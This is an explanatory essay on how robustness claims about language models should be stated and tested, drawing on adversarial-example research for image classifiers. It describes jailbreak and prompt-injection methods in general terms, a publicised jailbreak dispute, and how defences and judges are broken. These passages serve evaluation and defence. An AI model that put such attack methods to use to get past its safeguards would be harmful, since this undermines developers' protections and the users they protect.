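# Standards of Proof for Robustness Claims about General-Purpose Language Models

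## What does a robustness claim about a language model say?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue or answer the text a user gives it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer these programs as general-purpose models, meaning that one model serves many tasks and no single specification separates correct output from incorrect output. The same model may translate a recipe for one customer and repair a payroll program for another. It has also learned things that its developer would rather not share with everyone, so the developer adds safeguards. These include training the model to refuse some requests, filtering its input and output, and monitoring how people use the system. One safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes requests that touch on sensitive areas such as biology to a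 less capable model, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks on these systems into two broad kinds, according to whose intention the attacker defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer. For example, a school's tutoring assistant may be allowed to give hints but not to write pupils' essays. A pupil who gets the whole essay by asking for it as a speech in a play has jailbroken the assistant. In a prompt injection, somebody else works against the user by hiding instructions in material that the model will read. Researchers test for this harmlessly by planting an instruction in a document to print a fixed phrase, such as "Hacked", and checking whether the model prints it when a user asks for a summary.

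Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving as intended while someone tries to make it misbehave. Developers often say their models are robust, but a buyer or regulator learns little from that claim alone, as a dispute from the week of Fable 5's release shows.

### The six parts of a claim

Shortly after the release, a pseudonymous hacker called Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. The company told SecurityWeek that nearly all language models can be coaxed past their conversational refusals, a well-known weakness, and that doing so does not affect the separate classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous use) on which the strongest protections depend. It added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest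 contained only general information already in public sources.

Pliny and Anthropic mostly meant different things by robustness, so "Fable 5 is robust" could be false in Pliny's sense and true in Anthropic's. Pliny was describing the model's refusals, and counted any useful answer on a forbidden topic as a failure. Anthropic was describing the model together with its classifiers, which failed only if they let through meaningful help towards something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

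To settle such a dispute, whoever makes the claim has to specify six things: the system and its version, the forbidden outcome, the permitted inputs, the attacker's access and budget, the scope of the claim (every input, a share of inputs, or no failure found within a given budget), and the confidence the evidence supports.

A robustness claim needs to identify the configuration tested and the date of the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one underlying model, released with different levels of safeguards. A customer therefore learns little from a test of "the model" unless the tester names the configuration. In a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic also warns that the classifiers may change in response to feedback or experience, so a result from June may not hold in September.

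Identifying the forbidden outcome requires a judge, meaning a person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), adopts a definition in which an attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and disguises it. The attack succeeds if the judge finds that the response fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge does not see the disguised version, because its wording may have changed too much to show that intent. Any mistakes the judge makes carry over into claims that use this definition.

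The outcome can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block, among other things, the discovery of software flaws that other widely available models cannot find. That category shrinks whenever a competitor's model improves. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today would not help them because every scanner detects it.

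Permitted inputs and attacker powers together form most of what security researchers call a threat model. Research on image classifiers made a written threat model a standard requirement. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that without one, a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A written threat model also protects the defender. If a developer claims robustness only to changes below a certain size, an attack that uses a larger change has not broken the defence, though it may show that the defence is of little practical use. The restrictions are different for language models. Xu and colleagues, for instance, assume that the attacker can neither retrain the model nor write the opening words of its answer. This assumption is reasonable for many chat products but not for a model whose weights anyone can download.

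An attacker's access ranges from black-box (sending queries and reading replies) to white-box (also having the model's parameters). *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis (Maloyan, 2026), adds limits on the number of queries, computation and time. Security defenders have long assumed that the attacker knows how the defence works and lacks at most an easily replaced secret, such as a key. A robustness claim that holds only while attackers don't know about the filters can become false once someone describes them online.

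### Worst case and average

The quantifier makes the largest difference to the number that a developer can report. Maloyan writes worst-case robustness as

robustness(*f*) = 1 − sup { risk(*a*, *f*) : *a* ∈ *A* }

where *f* is the system, *A* is the set of permitted attacks, and risk(*a*, *f*) is the expected damage from attack *a*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The symbol "sup" stands for the highest value that the risk reaches, or comes arbitrarily close to, over the whole set. Only the best attack counts, and adding a thousand feeble ones to the set changes nothing.

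An average measure replaces that highest value with a weighted mean. Suppose *A* contains a hundred techniques, and one always works while the other ninety-nine never do. With equal weights, the average robustness is 0.99, but the worst-case robustness is 0. The worst-case figure is the one that matters once the working technique becomes widely known.

Benchmark scores are also averages, taken over a distribution of prompts instead of weighted attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Such a score helps a buyer compare models on the same prompts, but it does not identify the worst prompt. Random testing is also unlikely to find a rare failure. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random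 trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An attacker does not choose prompts at random and may find that failure deliberately.

Even under the worst-case formula, robustness depends on whether the attacker must use the same technique for every request, because an attack's risk is an average over requests. Suppose there are ten forbidden requests and ten techniques, and each technique unlocks exactly one request, with no two unlocking the same one. If the attacker must use a single technique throughout, the success rate is 10% and robustness is 0.9. If the attacker may use a different technique for each request, all ten requests succeed and robustness is 0. The first calculation concerns universal jailbreaks, which are single reusable techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain. The second concerns jailbreaks of any sort. Developers can honestly report very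 different results for the two. In June 2026 Anthropic stated that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable, and also that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal ones.

### Refutation is easier than proof

"No permitted input produces the forbidden output" is a universal statement, so one input that produces the output refutes it. Ten thousand failed attacks show only that those ten thousand inputs did not produce it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, finds the same asymmetry throughout computer security, where observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. Nasr and colleagues write that an empirical evaluation of a language model defense can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

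Sceptics should keep this asymmetry in mind too. Someone who predicts that a safeguard will fail but gives no date can never be shown wrong. Herley mentions having used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't prove the password safe or refute anyone who calls it unsafe.

The unrestricted universal claim is clearly false for today's general-purpose models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Developers therefore have to make narrower claims, and what counts as a refutation depends on the claim. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) explain that, for image classifiers, a single counterexample refutes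 a guarantee covering every change within a stated limit, but not a reported success rate, because the rate already allows for some failures.

### Four grades of evidence

The strongest kind of evidence is a certificate, a proof that covers every input in a set, including inputs nobody has tried. Its guarantee depends on its premises being true. Formal security proofs, as Herley notes, assume that an attacker cannot do certain things, and a successful attack can show that one of those assumptions is false.

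A statistical bound is a weaker claim. The tester draws prompts at random from a defined source, counts the failures, and infers an upper limit on the failure rate with a stated confidence. The limit applies only to prompts from that source.

Most public robustness claims about leading models rest on a failed search, in which capable people or programs tried to break the system and could not. Anthropic reported that its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable's safeguards, which means looking for failures as an attacker would. Even after this search, Anthropic did not make the universal claim that no jailbreak would work, and wrote that it suspects perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any provider.

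Some robustness claims estimate the cost of a successful attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines this cost as the dollars an attacker should expect to spend trying techniques from a finite pool before finding one that works on a set fraction of a domain's requests. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, in the July results, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken.

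Researchers disagree about whether the effort needed to attack a model is a measure of its robustness. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compare a model that complies at once with one that complies on the tenth attempt. Both have a 100% attack success rate, although the second takes ten times the effort to attack, and classical security has long rated systems by the effort needed to breach them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had argued that if an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another, the first is no more robust. The two positions are closer than they look, because a tenfold increase matters little when the original effort is tiny, and effort deters attackers only when it is more than they can manage or outweighs what they hope to gain.

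### One vague claim, rewritten

Suppose a company advertises that its assistant is "highly resistant to jailbreaks". The system is version 4.1 with its filters as of 1 March, the attacker has an ordinary customer account, and the forbidden outcome is chemical weapon instructions that two chemists judge usable. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on at least 80% of 500 listed requests. Even with these details fixed, the company could mean any of the following (all figures are invented).

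| Grade | Precise claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof over a set | For each of the 500 requests, the input filter blocks every version that replaces up to three words with synonyms from a published list. | One such version that gets through, or a false premise, for instance that customers use the same filter that the company analysed. |
| Statistical bound | Of the chemistry questions that customers sent in March, at most 1 in 1,000 draws the forbidden output, with 95% confidence. | Far too many failures in a fresh random sample of those questions, or evidence that the first sample was not random. |
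| Failed search | Forty testers who knew how the filters work spent 2,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. | Evidence that one of them did find one, or that the search was smaller than stated. |
| Estimated cost | An attacker who works through a published pool of 200 techniques will spend $20,000 on average before finding a universal jailbreak (95% interval: $15,000 to $27,000). | Repeated runs of the same procedure that succeed for much less. |

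The proof is the easiest of these to refute and also the narrowest. It does not cover an attacker who replaces a fourth word. A single harmful answer would not refute the statistical claim, but ten failures in a new sample of 3,000 would be strong evidence against it, since a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce ten or more only about 0.1% of the time.

Unlike the other claims, a report of a failed search can't be refuted by a later attack. If a stranger finds a universal jailbreak in April, the report is still true because it describes what forty people did before then, but the conclusion that customers drew from it is wrong. A company therefore runs little risk of being proved wrong when it reports a failed search, and the reader has to ask how good the searchers were and what they were allowed to try. Similarly, if someone breaks the assistant for $300 with a technique outside the pool,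 the literal cost estimate still holds, but a customer who took $20,000 for the price of an attack would have good reason to feel misled.

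## What standard of evidence did research on image classifiers arrive at?

The demand for a written threat model, and much of the work on certificates, grew out of research on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "cat", "frog" and "lorry". In 2013 researchers reported that they could make an accurate classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that a person would not notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Other researchers spent years proposing and breaking defences, and this work showed them what evidence a claim of robustness needs.

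### A claim that anyone can check

Most of this research follows the convention that the attacker may change a picture in any way that keeps it within a small distance ε of the original. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so an attacker can make a few large changes or many tiny ones. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

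The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right under every permitted change.

If a developer claims that a classifier recognises a particular picture of a frog after any change of up to ε = 8/255 to each pixel value, a critic can refute the claim by publishing one altered picture that the classifier mislabels. Anyone can then subtract one picture from the other, confirm that no value changed by more than 8 out of 255, run the classifier and read the label. Researchers choose ε small enough that the picture still shows a frog after any permitted change, so any other label is a mistake. Nobody has to judge whether the output is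 harmful or whether it fulfils the intent of a request.

This precision requires a narrow claim. An attacker who shifts the frog sideways or alters the colour balance of the whole picture may exceed ε, even though a person would still easily recognise the frog. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) therefore treats robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

### How the early defences failed

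Checking a counterexample is easy, but finding one can be hard. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, each of which can take up to 17 values under the usual limit, so there can be about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted pictures. Attackers search this set with calculus. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern classifiers, computes its answer through layers of simple arithmetic, and the gradient gives the direction in which small changes to the colour values would increase its error fastest. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeats one step, often hundreds of times:

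*x*ᵢ₊₁ = Proj( *x*ᵢ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*)) )

Here *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the network moves away from the correct class *y*, and α is the step size. "Proj" pulls back any colour value that has passed the limit.

Many early defences stopped gradient-based attacks by spoiling the gradient, but the adversarial examples still existed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference whose inventors claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are missing, random or numerically useless because of how the defence works. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's inventors had set.

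One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so an attack has no useful gradient to follow. The inventors reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each colour value by at most about 8/255. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner left the defence in place but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth function, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

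The inventors had also combined their encoding with adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to label them correctly. They reported 80% accuracy for the combination, but the new attack cut this to 30%. Adversarial training alone reaches about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier easier to fool, although the reported accuracy had made it look much more robust.

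Another defence, which resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it, failed in a similar way. Its inventors had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging the gradient over just a sample of those choices reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Adversarial training fared better, in that the attacks fooled adversarially trained networks on many pictures but no more than their developers had already reported.

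Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no one in 2017 tested a new defence with an adaptive attack, one designed to defeat that particular defence. A third of new defences had such a test in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To see whether this had solved the problem, they chose thirteen recent defences from the top conferences to illustrate different ideas, and circumvented all thirteen. For most, they reduced accuracy to that of an undefended classifier.

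They needed no new techniques to do this. Some of the defences' inventors had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, with little thought for how their own defence differed. Others had designed their attack to maximise a quantity that did not track success, so even finding the maximum could have failed to fool the classifier. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the inventors had tried. I find this result more worrying than the one from 2018, because these inventors knew what an adaptive attack was and had published evidence of having tried one.

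 The care that an inventor takes over a test is therefore weak evidence unless somebody else has also tried to break the defence.

### The rules that followed

The rules that emerged from these failures follow the usual security assumption that the attacker knows everything about the defence except any random numbers it will draw. The attack comes after the defence is final, and if the defence changes, somebody has to design a new attack.

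Testers should also score the classifier on each picture using whichever attack works best on that picture, since an attacker can use a different attack on each one.

Sanity checks help a tester notice a broken attack. An attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that does not, and many small steps should beat a single large one. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. Raising the limit on how much the attack may change the image should raise the success rate, and with no limit the attack should always succeed, since the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. The thermometer encoding failed one of these checks in its inventors' own results. Their direct attack reduced accuracy to 80%, while adversarial examples made using a different network reduced it to 67%.

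Passing the checks does not prove that an attack is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as conclusive, although some defences that obfuscate gradients do not show them.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which removes one common source of error by fixing all the settings in advance. It runs four attacks in turn, three that use gradients in different ways and one that only queries the classifier. Each attack runs only on the pictures on which the earlier ones failed, so the final score reflects the best attack on each picture.

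Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard, around the automated test AutoAttack, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". To deal with this problem, RobustBench excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, give random outputs or run an optimisation loop on each picture, since these features tend to defeat standard attacks without adding much robustness. It also flags results that may be unreliable and invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks. The classifier that led the CIFAR-10 board in 2021 kept 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best known attack, so other attacks had found almost nothing that AutoAttack missed. Image researchers could rely this much on automated tests because algorithms that need little compute attack classifiers far better than people do, whereas human experts still often beat algorithms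 at attacking language models, as Nasr and colleagues point out.

Even a sound measurement of robust accuracy is an average over test pictures. Jung and Szyller created weak points in a network by giving 1% of its training pictures the wrong label, choosing pictures that already lay near the border between two classes. After adversarial training, a change of at most 8/255 restored the true label for 91.10% of the planted pictures that the network had learned to mislabel, while an ordinary attack at the same limit succeeded on 36.82% of normal pictures. They had designed the planted pictures to be fragile, so 91% is not an estimate of how often normal pictures fail. But adding these weak points hardly changed standard robust accuracy, so a tester who looked only at that number would have missed them.

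### Proof by following the arithmetic

Any attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may fool the classifier on more pictures. A certificate gives a lower bound. To certify a picture, a verifier must prove that the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, stays above zero under every permitted change. If it does, no adversarial example exists within the limit.

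Exact verifiers such as Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, determine whether any change allowed to the attacker would make the classifier err. They work on a common kind of network whose units, called ReLUs, pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If it is fixed which of the two each unit does, the remaining calculation is linear and easy to solve. But some units may do either, depending on the attacker's change, and 300 such units give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can discard many combinations at once, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and that difficult instances often can't be solved in practice.

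Calculating limits on the margin takes less computation than finding its exact minimum. In interval bound propagation, the verifier replaces each colour value with the range it could take, works out the range of every unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. The ranges always include the true values, but they are often much too wide.

For example, suppose that one colour value may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, that units A and B both copy it, and that the margin is A − B + 0.1. A and B are always equal, so the margin is always 0.1 and the picture is safe. Interval bound propagation keeps only the range of each unit, 0.4 to 0.6. Its lowest possible margin therefore combines A = 0.4 with B = 0.6, which gives −0.1, so it cannot certify the picture. CROWN, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, bounds each unit with linear functions of the input. In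 this example, those functions preserve the equality of A and B, so CROWN computes a margin of 0.1 and certifies the picture.

Developers can also train a network to be easy to certify, by penalising it for the worst loss that the bounds allow. The crude intervals work better for this than tighter bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites one explanation, which is that tighter bounds make the training problem less smooth and harder to optimise. Networks trained in this way usually lose accuracy on unaltered pictures. Adversarially trained networks keep more of it but are harder to certify. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned the competing methods equally and compared them over the whole range of trade-offs, much of the apparent improvement of recent years shrank, especially at larger limits.

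Another option is to limit how quickly the network's output can change. A network has Lipschitz constant *K* if moving the input by a distance *d* never moves the output by more than *Kd*. Suppose a two-class network gives a positive number for "frog" and a negative one for "cat". If the output *f*(*x*) is 0.8 and *K* is 2, no change to the input smaller than 0.4 can reverse the answer. In general, the certificate holds within a distance of |*f*(*x*)|/*K*, called the certified radius.

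The constants of successive layers multiply. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, and the radius in the example shrinks to less than 0.001. Designers therefore build layers whose constant is at most 1. The certificate then requires no more computation than running the network once, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters.

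### Proof by adding noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier and needs no knowledge of the network's internal structure. The tester makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and records the labels the classifier assigns. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. The most common label becomes the output of a new, smoothed classifier.

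The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture. If an attacker shifts the picture a little, the cloud shifts with it, but the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so a label that was overwhelmingly common in the old cloud must still be common in the new one. The remaining step is to calculate how far the attacker would have to shift the picture before another label could become the most common.

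Take the case of two classes, and suppose the classifier labels a share *p* of the noisy copies "frog", with *p* above one half. The tester knows nothing else about the classifier and so has to assume whatever arrangement of "frog" and "cat" regions helps the attacker most. Cohen and colleagues show that in this worst case a flat boundary separates the two regions, at right angles to the attacker's direction of movement. A share *p* of the cloud lies on the "frog" side, which puts the boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from the picture. The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ runs the calculation backwards, from the share to the point. If the attacker moves the picture a distance *d* straight towards the boundary, the share of "frog" labels falls to

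Φ( Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ ).

"Frog" remains the most common label until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, when the share is exactly one half. The certified radius is therefore

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.326 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or 1.16. After a shift of 0.5, at least 91% of the noisy copies are still classified as "frog", and after a shift of 1.0 at least 63% are. If *p* were only 0.9, the radius would be 0.64.

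For more than two classes, the radius is *R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)), where *p*A is the share of the most common label and *p*B the share of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues also prove that this is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the shares alone, because for any larger shift the label would change for some classifier with the same shares.

In practice the tester has to estimate *p*. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to find a value that *p* exceeds with 99.9% confidence, and put that value into the formula. If 99,000 of the copies came out as "frog", the value would be about 0.989 and the radius would drop from 1.16 to just under 1.15. The certificate therefore carries a risk of error of at most one in a thousand for each picture. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, *p* might be slightly below 1, so the largest radius the tester can certify is about 3.8σ,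 or 1.9 in this example.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that deploys the original network without the noise gets no guarantee. More noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.0. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. But the method worked at a scale where other certificates had failed, and it certified 49% of the ImageNet test pictures at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5.

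### The gap between attack and proof

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended classifiers from RobustBench, the newest from 2024. The table lists some of these attack results alongside certified ones. Distances are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evidence | Pictures | Permitted change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, most robust classifier (Bunzel) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% |
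| AutoAttack, mean of 20 classifiers (Bunzel) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 76.36% |
| Lipschitz certificate (Hu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | 55.8% |
| Lipschitz certificate (Hu and colleagues) | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 22.4% |
| Smoothing certificate, 2019 (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 37% |

The two ℓ2 results for CIFAR-10 allow the closest comparison. An average defended classifier kept 76% accuracy under attack, while the Lipschitz network was certified for only 56% of images, even though its perturbation limit was smaller. These are different classifiers, so the true robust accuracy of either one need not lie between the two figures. Some of the gap exists because the proofs are conservative, and some may be due to attacks that nobody has found yet.

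The ImageNet results also show that certificates cover fewer pictures when they allow no risk of error. A certificate with a 0.1% risk of error covered 37% of pictures in 2019, whereas the Lipschitz certificate, which carries no such risk, covered 22.4% in 2026. Larger distances are harder to certify. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 2.0 of 24.8% on ImageNet and 12.5% on CIFAR-10. These figures may not be the highest reported. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), for instance, reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the leading methods in a 2023 survey.

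Image classification is among the easiest tasks to defend, because the list of possible answers is short, the correct one is known, and the attacker's changes are too small to notice. Yet the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison misclassifies about a quarter of the test pictures under attack. It also classifies only 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, against 99.5% for the best undefended classifier. On ImageNet, where RobustBench halves the ℓ∞ limit to 4/255, the thirty defended classifiers average 47% accuracy under attack.

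## What changes when inputs and outputs are open-ended text?

A test of an image classifier starts from a particular picture, a limit on how much the attacker may change it, and a correct label, but a jailbreak test usually has none of these. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that language models have made security problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Robustness to tiny changes in pictures is still largely unsolved after a decade of research, and they warn that another decade spent on the new problems may also fail to produce meaningful progress.

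### Inputs without a boundary

The limit on image attacks works because small changes to a picture's colour values don't change what it shows. Researchers have no comparable measure for text. "Take the tablets with food" and "Never take the tablets with food" differ by one word but give opposite advice. A French translation of the first sentence gives the same advice but shares almost no words with it. A limit on the number of changed words therefore allows some changes that reverse the meaning and forbids many rewordings that preserve it.

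A jailbreaker also has no reason to stay near an original prompt, since someone who wants forbidden instructions can phrase the question in any way. Researchers therefore almost always leave the input unbounded, according to Rando and colleagues. Some also let the attacker retrain the model. That would be pointless with an image classifier, since anyone can retrain one to make mistakes, but an attacker who retrains a language model can get the forbidden instructions from it.

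If testers place no limits on the input, some attacks that count as successful will be trivial. A user who types out a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it will get harmful text without having found a weakness. Testers need a rule that excludes such cases, but they have not agreed on one.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the attacker may only add 20 of them to the end of a request. The number of possible endings is

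100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰.

A computer that tried a billion endings a second would need 10⁹¹ seconds to try them all, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Size alone does not explain why text is harder, though, because a single CIFAR-10 picture has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions, as many as there are prompts of 756 tokens, or about a page. The larger difference is that colour values have an order. A value of 100 lies between 99 and 101, so an attacker can follow a gradient towards a more effective picture, and a verifier can cover all the values in a range with one calculation. Token number 5,000 does not lie between its neighbours in any useful sense, and no token lies halfway between two others.

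Rando and colleagues report that gradient-based attacks work less well on text than on images and typically produce gibberish. A failed automatic search for attacks is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

Prompts can also be very long, and an attack can run over many messages. The attacker reads each reply before writing the next message, so a tester has to consider strategies for choosing messages as well as the messages themselves. A system that refuses a request in the first message may grant it in the tenth, and single-message tests will not detect this.

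As Rando and colleagues acknowledge, a language model only has to avoid certain behaviour whatever the context, whereas an image classifier must be able to give every label in the right context. This arguably makes jailbreaks the simpler problem. But the easiest way to avoid the behaviour is to refuse every request, so a robustness claim means little unless the developer also shows that the system is still useful. Accuracy on unaltered pictures shows this for a classifier, but no single test shows it for a general-purpose model.

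### Replies that vary

Most language models choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick a less likely token, and at zero they should always pick the most likely one. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), one attack succeeded 2% of the time at temperature 0 and 20% of the time at temperature 1. But when Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tried four attacks on five models in *The Great Pretender*, changing the model's temperature moved success rates in no consistent direction, and by at most 18 percentage points.

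Because replies are random, the measured success rate also depends on how many replies the tester draws. Suppose each reply to a request has a 2% chance of being harmful. A team that draws one reply per request will measure 2% on average, while a team that draws 50 and counts a success if any is harmful will measure 64%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, find such mismatched comparisons in well-cited jailbreak studies. They liken them to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

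### Who decides what counts as harm

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the criterion testers care about from the judge used as a proxy for it. A precise criterion can still be useless, such as "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'". Early jailbreak studies used a criterion that was nearly as easy to check. They counted an attack as successful if the reply did not begin with a stock refusal phrase, so a rambling reply with no harmful content would count as a success.

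Most researchers now use a program as the judge, because experts are expensive and a study may produce thousands of replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tests six common automated judges on the same human-labelled replies. The judges define success differently. JailbreakBench uses a language model to give one overall verdict. StrongREJECT scores refusals as zero and rates other replies on how specific and convincing they are. JADES breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

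One of Mu's two data sets contains 330 replies, none of them an outright refusal, and people had labelled 73 of them successful jailbreaks. JADES matched the human labels on 95.2% of the replies and JailbreakBench on 85.5%. Mu's other statistics imply that JailbreakBench, despite matching most of the labels, flagged about 85 replies, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 of the 73 jailbreaks. It would have put the success rate at 26%, when the true rate was 22%. The error is that small only because the wrongly flagged replies partly offset the missed jailbreaks.

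JADES also did best on the other data set, although that result carries less weight because its own developers had built the data set.

Judges can disagree by much more than this. On two of the models tested with *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that run over several messages, the choice between two judges changed the measured success rate by about 30%. The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same text, since it is often a language model whose replies vary randomly. Monteuuis and colleagues counted an attack as successful only after ten harmful verdicts in a row. Under that rule, one attack's success rate was 86% with the judge's temperature at 0 and 32% with it at 1. Setting the temperature to 0 makes verdicts repeatable, but they can still be wrong.

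The judge can also be too similar to the defence. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a developer runs the tester's judge on every reply and blocks whatever it flags. The system then gets a perfect score, even if it lets through every harmful reply the judge misses.

### When false alarms outnumber the harm

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. If θ is the true share of harmful replies, then on average

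flagged share = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula to show that raw scores from an imperfect judge are biased, and that the bias is upwards when the true share is low.

Suppose 0.1% of replies are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which would be very good by the standards of this field. Out of 100,000 replies, 100 are harmful and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. In total it flags 1,089 replies, or about 1.1% of them all, and only about 8% of the flagged replies are harmful.

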